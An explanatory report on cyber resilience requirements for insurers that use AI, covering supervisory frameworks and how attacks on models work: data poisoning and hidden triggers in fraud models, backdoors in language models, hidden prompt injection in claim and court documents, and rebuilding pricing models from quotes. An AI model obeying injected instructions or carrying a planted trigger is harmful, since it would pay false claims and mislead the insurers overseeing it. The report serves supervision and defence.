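# Cyber resilience requirements for insurers that use AI, and how assessment frameworks treat attacks on models

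## How insurers use AI and what a cyber resilience assessment measures

Insurance supervisors, the public authorities that license and oversee insurers, require them to be cyber resilient, meaning able to prevent, withstand, detect and recover from cyber incidents while keeping essential services running. An insurer demonstrates this through assessments, in which it grades its defences against a list of expected measures, and through tests, in which people deliberately attack or disrupt its systems. Supervisors wrote most of these requirements with ordinary software in mind, but insurers now also depend on machine-learning models. A model carries extra risks because it learned its behaviour from data. An attacker can corrupt that data, or use the model's answers to work out information the insurer meant to keep secret.

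Insurers also sell cover against cyberattacks. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), the sector's standard-setting body, distinguishes the underwriting risk in the policies an insurer sells from the insurer's own risk of attacks on its operations (*Cyber risk and operational resilience*). Resilience requirements deal with own risk. Such attacks can put an insurer out of business. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026) cites Einhaus, a German insurer that filed for insolvency in August 2025, two years after an attack with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

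### Where insurers use AI

Insurers have long used predictive models to analyse data, and they now use AI in most parts of the business. The IAIS's *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives examples such as models that assess natural-catastrophe risk from satellite images, price motor cover from driving data, check invoices and doctors' notes, and chat with customers reporting a loss. For security purposes, it helps to distinguish predictive AI, which outputs a label or a number such as a fraud score or a price, from generative AI, which produces text or images and includes large language models.

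Estimates of how many insurers use AI depend on who runs the survey and how. In *Keynote Address by Mr Clement Lau*, Lau (2026), an executive director of Hong Kong's insurance supervisor, the Insurance Authority, reported the results of its 2025 industry survey. It found that 26% of insurers had not yet considered AI, 36% were exploring it, 17% were piloting or testing it, 16% had partly implemented it and 5% had fully implemented it. Large insurers were implementing AI while small ones hesitated, and most uses were internal, such as process optimisation and data processing.

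The European figures look much higher. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors in the EU, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries about generative AI alone (EIOPA, 2026). Of these insurers, 65% were already using it and another 23% planned to adopt it within three years, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). Most users were still at the proof-of-concept stage. For customer-facing applications, the share at that stage was 75%, according to the newsletter *EIOPA flags AI gaps in insurance distribution*.

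The two surveys are hard to compare. Hong Kong put pilots in a separate category, whereas EIOPA counted insurers with only a proof of concept as users. Adding Hong Kong's pilots to its partial and full implementations gives 38%, the nearest equivalent to EIOPA's 65%. The Hong Kong question also covered all types of AI.

Two of EIOPA's other findings matter more for security than the headline finding. First, about 64% of the reported uses were back-office tools, such as those that extract data from invoices, audio recordings or medical reports. Claimants, garages and clinics write many of these documents, so an outsider's text can reach the model even if no customer interacts with it directly. Second, insurers relied heavily on third-party providers of data, models, software or computing. They bought finished products or built on models that someone else had trained, so they may know little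 about the training data. Respondents showed some awareness of these risks, ranking cybersecurity second among the risks of generative AI, behind hallucinations (fluent but false output). About 49% had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023.

### What an assessment measures

Frameworks differ by jurisdiction, but a full assessment tends to follow the same stages. It starts with inherent risk, the level of cyber risk before security measures are taken into account. An insurer that sells through an app, stores medical records and depends on a dozen suppliers has a higher inherent risk than a small firm with a few corporate clients. The assessor then compares the insurer's controls (measures that lower a risk, such as access limits, logging or testing) with those expected at that level of risk, and assigns a maturity level, a grade for how fully the expected controls are in place.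 Tests then check whether the controls work. They range from discussions around a table to the threat-led test, a secret simulated attack on live systems that is based on intelligence about real attackers. Any gaps found go into a remediation plan.

Hong Kong's Cyber Resilience Assessment Framework (CRAF), in force since January 2025, follows this outline closely. As Lau described it, an insurer rates its inherent risk as high, medium or low, measures itself against between 90 and 221 control principles in seven domains, and submits an improvement plan with target dates.

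A maturity level reflects only the items on the assessment's list. If the list has no item on a fraud model's training data, an insurer can earn the highest level without checking who can write to that data. The inherent-risk stage can have a similar gap. If its questionnaire counts only servers, suppliers and customer records, an insurer gets the same score whether people or a model decide claims. Test results also depend on the scenario. If a team is told to reach the claims database, the result won't show whether the fraud model can be fooled.

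### One fraud model, taken apart

Security specialists traditionally have three aims. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read something, integrity means that nobody can change it without authority, and availability means that it works when people need it. These aims also apply to a model, such as one an insurer uses to give every incoming motor claim a fraud score. Low-scoring claims go straight to payment, and high-scoring claims go to an investigator. An attacker could target four parts of this system.

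| Part | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: past claims, each labelled honest or fraudulent | Claimants' personal records leak | Planted claims or false labels teach the model to pass a certain fraud | Loss of the data prevents retraining |
| Model files: the learned numbers that produce the score | A competitor or a fraud ring copies them | An intruder alters them or swaps the file | Ransomware locks them and claims pile up |
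| Query interface: the channel through which claims go in and scores come out | Scores reveal how the model decides, or whose records it learned from | A fraudster adjusts a false claim until it scores low | A flood of slow queries holds up honest claims |
| Outside supplier: the firm that provides the model or its data | A breach at the supplier exposes the insurer's claims | The supplier delivers a model with a hidden flaw | An outage stops fraud screening at many insurers at once |

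Ordinary controls address many of the problems in this table. Encryption and access limits protect the files, backups let the insurer recover from deletion, and contracts can require suppliers to report breaches. The problems in the integrity column are harder to address. A planted claim arrives through the same web form as an honest one, from a customer authorized to use it, and the server that scores it is working normally, so security monitoring has nothing to flag. The harm is also difficult to find afterwards. An auditor can check a falsified ledger entry against a receipt, but there is no equivalent record for a model that has learned to approve one repair shop's invoices too readily. The insurer can compare that model with an earlier clean version only if it kept one.

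### The attacks by name

The standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published its current taxonomy in March 2025. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals match the three traditional aims, except that researchers in this field tend to say "privacy" where security staff say "confidentiality". The taxonomy is voluntary guidance.

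In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or changes some of a model's training data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Poisoning can make a model worse in general or change its output on a few chosen cases. It can also install a backdoor, which makes the model give a wrong answer only when a later input contains a particular pattern. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the later input. An attacker may find this control easier to get if an insurer retrains on settled claims, since the same claimant can supply both. In model poisoning, a related attack, the attacker tampers with the model's parameters directly, for example from inside a supplier.

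A manipulated input is one that an attacker has altered so that a trained model produces the wrong output. Researchers call this evasion, and it leaves the model itself unchanged. The input usually stays close to a genuine one, and a human reader may not notice the change.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models in which someone places text in material the model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. For example, an attacker could add a line of white type at the foot of a medical report instructing the model to recommend payment. NIST's index lists prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy because a hijacked model can stall, give a false result or disclose data.

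Model theft, or extraction, means copying a model. An attacker can take the model's files from a server in a conventional break-in, or rebuild the model from its answers to many queries, which requires only access to the interface. Membership inference means working out from a model's answers whether a given person's record was in its training data. If a health insurer trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, finding that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

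Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical kind. In these attacks, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and works through interfaces open to normal users. Insurers offer the public several such interfaces, including quotation pages and claims portals.

According to the same NIST taxonomy, much of modern cryptography rests on formal proofs of security under stated conditions, but the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. Some published results also put theoretical limits on how well common defences can work. Most defences are used because they seem to work in practice, and a new attack technique may defeat them. A tick beside "defence against poisoning" is therefore weaker evidence than a tick beside "encryption of stored data", even if both count equally towards a maturity level. The taxonomy does not cover conventional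 attacks on the computers that host a model, so an insurer also needs a conventional cybersecurity taxonomy.

### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

Much of what financial supervisors published on AI and cyber risk in 2026 concerned attackers who use AI against ordinary systems, rather than attacks on AI models. The supervisors were responding to frontier models, the most capable of their time, that find software flaws on their own. Currat and colleagues name Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and list responses to Mythos from financial authorities in nine jurisdictions. Germany's supervisor called on firms to install security fixes faster and announced short, targeted IT inspections. The British authorities asked firms to act on vulnerabilities, third-party risk, access and recovery.

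On 21 May 2026, New York's financial regulator sent two letters to the firms it oversees, one about frontier models. According to the law firm Willkie's briefing, *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), the letters add no legal requirements but signal that the regulator expects concrete steps. On 31 July, the European Supervisory Authorities warned in their *ESA Statement on frontier AI models* (2026) that such models could hit many firms at once through shared infrastructure. In October, the G7 finance ministers approved joint drills on AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Sellers's *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (2026).

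Two incidents collected by Currat and colleagues show that the threat is real, though neither was an attack on a model that the victim relied on. In one, a single hacker breached nine Mexican government agencies, using commercial AI coding agents for an estimated 75% of the remote activity. In the other, fraudsters faked the video and voices of senior colleagues on a live call and persuaded an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer USD 25.6 million.

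The remedies only partly overlap. Faster patching and better monitoring make it harder for an intruder using AI to get in, so they also protect a fraud model's files and stored training data. But they don't stop a poisoned claim submitted through the normal claims process. An insurer could meet every request in the 2026 letters about intruders and still not know whether its own models are easy to fool.

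Some cases fall under both headings. The IAIS mentions fraudsters who use generative AI to produce a picture of a car with false damage. Using the picture to deceive a human claims handler is fraud carried out with AI. If the fraudster has also adjusted it to get past an image-checking model, it is a manipulated input too, and the insurer needs defences against both.

### What the international standard-setter asks for

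The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) has members from more than 200 jurisdictions. It writes the Insurance Core Principles, the global baseline for supervision. Its application papers explain these principles with advice and examples but don't add requirements. The IAIS has no direct power over insurers, so its views take effect when national supervisors adopt them.

In 2018, before insurers had language models to protect, the IAIS published an application paper on supervising insurers' cybersecurity. The paper followed the G7's cybersecurity elements for the whole financial sector, such as governance, monitoring, response and recovery.

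In its July 2025 paper on AI, the IAIS concluded that the existing principles still suit AI and proposed no new standards, but it named data poisoning, input attacks and model extraction among the risks. In the section on security, it calls for assessments that cover AI-specific vulnerabilities, and it suggests regular adversarial testing and continuous monitoring to detect poisoning. Trained experts should carry out penetration tests and red teaming (exercises in which specialists play the attacker). An insurer that buys its AI remains responsible for it and should assess the security risks, such as prompt injection and poisoning.

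The list covers sensible topics but offers little practical guidance. The security section sets no minimum frequency for tests and no standard for passing one, and it does not mention membership inference. The paper describes adversarial testing as feeding the system invalid inputs and observing how it behaves, which is too narrow to cover the attacks it names. A model may handle impossible dates and missing fields well and still accept a false claim in which every field is valid. The IAIS refers readers to NIST's taxonomy for technical detail, but its link leads to the 2023 edition, which NIST had replaced four months earlier.

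The IAIS's *Application Paper on operational resilience objectives and toolkit* (February 2026) assumes that disruptions will happen. An insurer should identify its critical services, decide how much disruption each can bear (the impact tolerance), test itself against severe but plausible scenarios, and fix the problems it finds. The practices described include annual testing and joint testing with suppliers. The paper does not cover the security of insurers' models, and its only reference to AI concerns tools that supervisors might use in their own work. Timing may partly explain this, because the IAIS drew the toolkit from a survey of its members in late 2024, and the 32 authorities that replied could report only what they were doing or planning then.

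Several of the general recommendations would still help if a supervisor applied them to models. Retraining a model is a change to a system, and the IAIS suggests testing changes in a separate environment and keeping a plan for reverting to the previous state. For a fraud model, that would mean storing a version from before any poisoning. Impact tolerances suit models less well. The paper quotes the Canadian supervisor's version, whose measures include outage time, diminished service, lost data and the number of customers affected. A poisoned fraud model keeps scoring claims at the usual speed, with no outage or lost data, and the first sign of trouble may be a rise in claims costs some months later.

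## Poisoned training data and manipulated claims

An attacker who wants false claims paid can corrupt the training data of an insurer's model or manipulate a claim so that the model misjudges it. Researchers have done both in experiments, a few of them on insurance data. There is much less evidence of attacks on real insurers' models.

### How poisoning works

The simplest form of poisoning changes only the labels that mark past claims as honest or fraudulent. If enough fraudulent claims are labelled honest, the model learns to pass similar claims. Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, flipped 5% of the labels in a set of insurance claims and trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its accuracy fell by 22%.

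The large drop Kure and colleagues report from so few false labels may not be typical. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, flipped labels in network traffic records. At 5% corruption, both of the models they attacked still classified more than 99% of cases correctly. At 20%, one stayed at 98.9% and the other fell to 88.2%. Their traffic data was very easy to classify, though, so insurers can't assume the same tolerance for messier claims data. Kure and colleagues describe corrupting their data before splitting it into training and test sets. If they did, some of the test labels were false too, but at a 5% rate that explains only about five points of the drop.

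An attacker can also plant whole records to influence a single future decision. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who poisons a lender's training data so that the resulting model approves that one loan. Calculating exactly how robust even a simple linear model is to such an attack is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. The paper instead provides upper and lower bounds on robustness.

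A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is the hardest kind of poisoning to notice. The planted records share an unusual combination of features and are all labelled "honest", so the model learns to associate that combination with honesty. Later, it accepts a false claim that carries the trigger but classifies every other claim as before. Nassiri and colleagues cite an attack by Pleiter and colleagues that planted a trigger in tabular data without falsifying any labels. A fraud ring might therefore file small genuine claims that carry the trigger, which the insurer itself would label honest.

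### Routes into an insurer's model

Insurers buy much of their data. The Royal Gazette's *Threat of AI ‘poisoning’ raises concerns for insurers* (2025) reports that Edin Imsirovic, a director at the insurance rating agency AM Best, singled out this reliance on complex third-party data when he warned about poisoning. An attacker who corrupts one supplier's data can reach every insurer that buys it, and the buyers may have no record of who wrote each entry.

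An attacker can poison a model without breaking into the insurer's systems by submitting claims that are later used for retraining, but this is slow. The claimant chooses what a claim contains, but the insurer chooses its label after paying or investigating it. To plant 250 "honest" records, a fraud ring has to get 250 claims paid, each with a policy, a premium and a believable loss. This is easier for someone who already handles claims in bulk, such as a repair shop, a clinic or an employee of the insurer.

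How soon poisoned records affect a model depends on how the insurer updates it. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) presents a way to add records to a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The method applies to gradient-boosted trees, which are commonly used for tabular data. Each decision tree in such a model corrects the errors of the trees before it. To test the method, the researchers added records containing a trigger to a clean model. After the update, the trigger worked on every test record that contained it.

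An insurer that starts from a pre-trained model is also exposed to any poisoned data the developer trained it on. For language models, that data includes public web pages that anyone can write. Tabular foundation models, the newer type that Nassiri and colleagues attacked, can also be poisoned through the examples a user gives them. The developer trains such a model on many tables in advance, and the user supplies labelled examples with each new case instead of retraining it. Poisoned examples affect the next prediction.

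### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a language model's training text, such as 0.1%, to poison it. Under that assumption, larger models would need more poison, because developers train them on more text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). The smallest standard training set held 6 billion tokens, or word pieces, and the largest 260 billion.

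The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text without it. The team compared the two outputs' perplexity, a score for how unpredictable text is, and counted a rise of 50 as a clear success.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. That model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, which gave it no protection.

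Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Fine-tuning is closer to an insurer's situation, since few insurers train a language model from scratch but some may adapt one to their own claim files.

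The study used models that were small by the standards of current commercial ones, and the triggered behaviours were simple. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that commercial models go through later. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. In its summary, Anthropic called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the documents before the defender inspects them. It also argued that attackers' main difficulty is getting material into the training data at all, and that the number of documents matters less.

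The study covered language models, so it is relevant to insurers' claims assistants and document-reading tools. It gives no reason to expect that 250 records would be enough to poison a fraud or pricing model trained on tabular data.

### Hidden triggers in tabular models

Later experiments have tested the kinds of model that insurers use for scores and prices. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, planted triggers in five tabular data sets and attacked four types of model, including XGBoost, a popular version of gradient-boosted trees. When they poisoned 1% of the training records in US census data, XGBoost gave the attacker's chosen answer, the less common one, for 98.5% of the records with the trigger. Its accuracy on clean records stayed at about 85%.

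They also used 284,807 card transactions, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. On this data, a trigger made XGBoost label almost every transaction as fraud. A fraudster wants fraud labelled as honest, and the paper gives a success rate of 99.87% for that direction. The figure probably means little, because it is too precise to come from the few hundred fraudulent transactions alone. It appears to include the honest ones, which the model would have passed anyway.

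Nassiri and colleagues measured how often a trigger makes a malicious record pass as harmless, which is what a fraudster would want. They planted 10 records in a table of 2,000 examples, or 0.5%. On one network traffic dataset, the trigger worked in 96% of cases on one tabular foundation model and in 99.7% on another. Even when they poisoned 20% of the examples, both models classified more than 99.8% of clean records correctly. One deliberately obvious version of the trigger used values ten standard deviations above the average, which a simple range check would catch. A weaker attacker, who could only choose which genuine and correctly labelled records went into the table, had no measurable effect.

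Both papers assume an attacker with a lot of access. Tajalli and colleagues assume someone who can read and edit the whole training set. When they limited the attacker's access to a tenth of the data, the attack on XGBoost still worked 95% of the time on the census records, but only 83% of the time on a smaller set of bank-marketing records. They also uploaded poisoned data to Google's commercial AutoML service, which trains models automatically. With 2% of records poisoned, the trigger worked at least 97% of the time on each of the five data sets, and the service issued no warning.

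### Why accuracy doesn't reveal a trigger

Suppose a fraud ring plants 250 records in a motor insurer's training set of 100,000 claims, or 0.25% of the data. Suppose also that this is enough to install a trigger, although neither tabular experiment tested a rate that low. The next year, the insurer receives another 100,000 claims, including 250 false ones that carry the trigger. If the model passes them all and the insurer pays 4,000 euros on each, the ring collects a million euros.

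If the model would otherwise have judged 95,000 of that year's claims correctly, including all 250 false ones, it now judges 94,750 correctly, and its accuracy drops from 95% to 94.75%. In a monthly sample of 10,000 claims, an accuracy of 95% typically varies by about 0.2 points by chance, so the drop would give nobody reason to investigate.

Even that small drop may not show up, because an insurer measures accuracy against labels, and a claim that it pays without investigation is usually recorded as honest. In that case, the 250 false claims count as correct answers. The same problem arises if the insurer tests the model on a held-out part of the poisoned training data, because planted records there carry the same labels. Accuracy is even less informative when fraud is rare. On the card data that Tajalli and colleagues used, a model that passed every transaction would be about 99.8% accurate.

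The share of fraud that the model catches is a better measure. If 2,000 of the year's claims are fraudulent, missing 250 that it would otherwise have caught lowers that share by 12.5 points, fifty times the change in accuracy. But the insurer can calculate the share only if it knows which paid claims were false. Random audits can supply some of these labels. If investigators examine 1,000 of the 100,000 claims, chosen at random, they have about a 92% chance of picking at least one with the trigger. They still have to recognise it as fraud, and one or two cases won't reveal the pattern.

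A requirement to monitor accuracy will therefore catch a model that is getting worse in general, but attackers design backdoors to leave overall accuracy intact. The IAIS recommends continuous monitoring to detect poisoning, and EIOPA has its own monitoring expectations, but the value of either depends on what the insurer measures. A more useful requirement would be to measure the share of fraud caught, broken down by type of claim and by repairer or clinic, using claims that investigators have checked independently of the model.

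### Claims shaped to pass a filter

People learned to write claims for automated filters long before insurers had modern machine learning. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) described how US health-care providers shape the billing codes they submit. Some of this is fraud, such as upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service than the one performed. Other cases are harder to judge. For example, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination, and to bill instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. The codes on such a claim are accurate, but they are chosen only to avoid a refusal.

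Finlayson and colleagues expected that billing teams could automate this search for codes that pass. They also described how altered images and notes could mislead a model. They added a calculated pattern, too faint for a person to see, to a photograph of a harmless mole. A classifier that had been more than 99% confident the mole was benign became 100% confident it was malignant. In a hypothetical case, a doctor replaces terms in a patient's notes with medical synonyms, and a model's estimate of opioid risk falls from high to low.

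In *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, the most direct recent test on insurance data, Pang and Li (2025) trained a generator to produce claims that fraud detectors would accept. They reported a 99% success rate without knowledge of the training data or the detector's internals, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. They used only 1,000 public records, which appear to come from motor insurance despite the paper's title, because their features include the vehicle claim and the severity of the incident. Their best detector was right 82.5% of the time before any attack. They counted a success whenever the detector accepted a batch of generated records, which doesn't show that a person could file such claims with supporting documents.

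Nassiri and colleagues tested manipulated inputs by making small calculated changes to records and comparing them with random changes of the same size. On one data set, at the largest size they tested, the calculated changes fooled XGBoost 64.7% of the time and the random ones 26.1%. So part of the attack's apparent success came from the model already being fragile. The test also let the attacker change every field, whereas a claimant can reword a description or adjust an amount but can't change the insurer's own record of when the policy began.

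To calculate the changes, the researchers first trained a copy of the target model on the target's probability scores. An insurer that shows claimants only a decision, and no score, gives an attacker less information for training such a copy.

Faked damage photographs have become a practical concern because image generators are cheap and easy to use. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) suggests that insurers ask for photographs from different angles with a reference object in view, require the original files, run detection software, or have an adjuster direct a live video inspection. The law firm gives no detection rates, and warns against checks so strict that they delay or wrongly deny honest claims. Live video has an advantage over detection software because it also deals with photographs adjusted to fool an image model.

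### Prompt injection in claim documents

A plaintiff in a Connecticut case against a weight-loss surgery practice tried prompt injection in a motion he filed in July 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. He hid a message in tiny white type that instructed any AI model processing the filing to agree with it. Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, recall that a Louisiana appeals judge had raised this possibility the previous November as a thought exercise. Liability insurers routinely receive court papers of this kind.

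The experiment closest to an insurer's work comes from lending. *PIBench* (Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber, 2026) tested 16 language models on assessing loan applications that contained 53 different attacks. The researchers then repeated the test with tagging, in which software marks every passage the lender didn't write and instructs the model to treat it as data. They work at Taktile, which supplies the tagging, so they have an interest in the result.

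Other benchmarks test agents (models that can use tools and take actions) on more general work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attack attempts. *LivePI* (2026) compares the channels through which injections arrive, and *INFUSE* (2026) covers 40 tasks.

| Benchmark | Setting | How often attacks worked |
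|---|---|---|
| Roelofs and colleagues | Loan assessment, 16 models | 6.8% on average, 2.3% with tagging |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Tool use, coding and computer use, 13 models | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| *LivePI* | Agents, by channel | 2% to 20% through email; group chat worked against every model |
| *INFUSE* | Agents on 40 tasks | 19.6% as judged by a language model, 15.4% by automatic checks |

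These rates aren't directly comparable. In the competition, an attempt counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also concealed it, but the attackers could see the full conversation. The choice of model still matters a great deal. Five models in the loan test resisted every attack without tagging, while the weakest failed more than a quarter of the time. In both that test and the competition, a model's developer or family predicted resistance better than its general capability did, so an insurer can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

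Roelofs and colleagues recorded no false alarms from tagging in 400 runs on harmless applications with suspicious-looking wording, such as a company with "Override" in its name. Most of the attacks that still worked were sophisticated ones inside uploaded documents, which is also where an insurer's assistant would encounter them. Some contained no instructions, such as a forged due-diligence report that explained away each of the applicant's problems. A human underwriter might believe that report too, and tagging can't help with a document that the model is supposed to read as evidence.

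A low failure rate gives limited reassurance if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 2.3% chance of success, a ring that submits 50 independent attempts has about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a wording that fails against a model once will often fail again.

### What the defences achieve and cost

Screening training data for unusual records, the obvious way to find planted ones, works badly against a careful attacker. Tajalli and colleagues ran two standard outlier detectors on census data in which they had planted 520 records. One detector flagged 520 records, all of them clean. The other found 94 of the planted records but also flagged 14,204 of the 25,528 clean ones, so an insurer would have to review more than half of its clean data.

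Methods built specifically to find backdoors did little better. Two of the four tested detected nothing, and a third failed in more than three-quarters of cases. The fourth, which removes parts of a neural network and retrains the rest, had mixed results. On the card data, it cut the trigger's success rate to 0.15% in one model but left it at 91% in another.

Kure and colleagues report that their defences restored 15% to 20% of accuracy on average. That helps against false labels, but it is not evidence that a defence removes a trigger, because a trigger does not reduce accuracy.

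Data provenance, a record of where each training record came from and who has changed it, is more useful for recovery than for detection. In *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree*, deleting the poisoned records from the finished model returned the trigger's success rate to that of a clean model. An insurer can do this only if it knows which records to delete, and good provenance could let it remove everything from one suspect clinic or supplier. Kure and colleagues caution that complete provenance records may not always be available, and that the main study of the method did not test it on large data sets.

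Finlayson and colleagues proposed a related measure for images and clinical data. A device would store a digital fingerprint of the data when capturing it, and investigators could later check whether anyone had changed the data. Hospitals would need IT systems that can store the fingerprints securely. The check would not detect that someone had staged a scene before taking the picture.

Simply retraining on fresh data sometimes weakens a trigger. Tajalli and colleagues simulated a change in the data and retrained two neural networks. The trigger's success rate fell to between 19% and 24% in one network but stayed above 91% in the other, so an insurer shouldn't rely on retraining alone to remove a trigger.

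A held-out check tests the model on claims that investigators have verified and that are never used in training. It exposes false labels if they damage the model enough, but it misses a trigger unless a test claim contains it. An insurer that keeps earlier versions of its model can also run the old and new versions on current claims and investigate those that only the new one passes. The studies above did not measure how well this comparison works, and legitimate changes to the model would cause many of the differences.

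Limited permissions reduce the harm when an attack succeeds. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) describes a system for car-warranty claims in which the language model handles one step, helps adjusters choose what to do next, and makes no financial decisions. An injected instruction there could produce a bad suggestion, but it couldn't release a payment. The paper did not test the design against attacks. Because the insurer still needs the adjusters, it gives up some of the savings from full automation.

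The time human review takes is easier to estimate than its benefit. At half an hour per claim, auditing the 1,000 claims in the earlier example would take 500 hours a year, roughly a third of one person's working time. Reviewers also need to see the original documents, because someone who reads only the assistant's summary can't tell whether hidden text has changed it.

### How often attackers target insurers' models

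Imsirovic called poisoning "a hidden risk threatening insurance underwriting" and warned that a compromised model might keep running undetected while its errors add up. The experiments support his account of how such an attack would behave, but they don't show that such attacks are happening. Pang and Li, Kure and colleagues, and Tajalli and colleagues all used existing data sets rather than working with a live insurer. In the Royal Gazette report, Imsirovic named no insurer that had suffered an attack. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care, although the motives existed. The Connecticut filing shows that people do try prompt injection on documents, but that attempt targeted whoever read the court papers.

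This lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because an insurer that discovers a false claim has little reason to ask whether someone had trained its model to accept it. Such attacks are probably rare, though, because ordinary fraud is easier. Someone who can succeed with an inflated invoice does not need to spend a year planting records. Pang and Li cite an estimate that fraud accounts for 3% to 10% of US medical insurance spending, or $21 billion to $71 billion.

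A deceptive claim is an attack on a model if the claimant chose its codes, wording or pixels because of how the model reacts to them. A forged invoice that would fool a human adjuster is ordinary fraud, even if a model processes it first. Upcoding can be either, and the claim may look the same in both cases. The distinction affects the remedy, since better investigators help against forged invoices, while a claim tuned to one model may call for changes to that model. An insurer that files every case under fraud, without recording which version of the model passed the claim and with what score, can't count the attacks on its models.

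## Theft of pricing models and leakage of policyholder data

An attacker can extract information from an insurer's model without disrupting it. The attacker may obtain the model itself, such as the rules that turn a driver's details into a price, or information about the people whose records the model learned from.

### Taking the files or rebuilding the model

Encryption, access limits and logging protect a model's files just as they protect a customer database, so an ordinary security assessment covers the theft of those files fairly well.

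An attacker can rebuild a model from its answers without breaking into the insurer's systems. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) uses "extraction" only for this method and calls copying files "direct theft". An insurer can't simply close the interface, because customers use it to get quotes.

OpenAI faced a similar problem in 2026, when a group extracted its models' protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the group did this by manipulating its exchanges with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or compromising a database.

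### Three quotes and a fourth price

Suppose a motor insurer charges a base price of 500 euros and multiplies it by 1.8 for young drivers and by 1.3 for drivers who live in a city. Someone knows that the tariff works by multiplication but doesn't know the numbers, and asks for three quotes.

| Driver | Price | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Older, rural | 500 | The base price |
| Young, rural | 900 | 900 ÷ 500 = 1.8 for young drivers |
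| Older, city | 650 | 650 ÷ 500 = 1.3 for city drivers |
| Young, city | No quote needed | 500 × 1.8 × 1.3 = 1,170 |

The method works because the tariff has three unknown numbers and each quote supplies one equation. Larger tariffs of the same kind are almost as easy to recover. Ten rating factors with five levels each produce 9,765,625 different prices, but an attacker can work them all out from 41 quotes, one for the base and four for each factor.

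Interactions between factors increase the number of quotes an attacker needs. If young city drivers have more accidents than the two factors imply, the insurer might charge them 1,350. The attacker would still predict 1,170 from the first three quotes and would need the fourth to discover the surcharge. In the ten-factor tariff, allowing a separate adjustment for every pair of levels raises the number of quotes to 761, and allowing one for every triple raises it to 8,441. An attacker may also have to find the boundaries between levels, such as the age at which a driver stops counting as young. Halving a range of 64 years until one year remains takes six more quotes.

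Collecting quotes is also a normal part of buying insurance. A customer might try several levels of excess, and a comparison site might request thousands of prices under a contract with the insurer. Any single query could come from a shopper or an attacker, but a shopper asks about a few versions of one real risk to choose a policy, while an attacker invents drivers and varies their details systematically to reconstruct the tariff. Rivals sample each other's prices too, and whether they may do so depends on the website's terms and on local trade-secret and competition law.

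### What copying a model costs

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used much the same arithmetic against Amazon and BigML, which both sold predictions online. They trained models on public data in their own accounts with each service. They then attacked those models through the normal query interface.

Their simplest target was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The services returned precise probabilities, so each answer gave one linear equation. A model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries were enough to solve for them. Tests on the team's own computers took 41 queries on average. The number of queries does not depend on how much data the owner used for training, so training on twenty years of claims does not make an insurer's model harder to copy this way.

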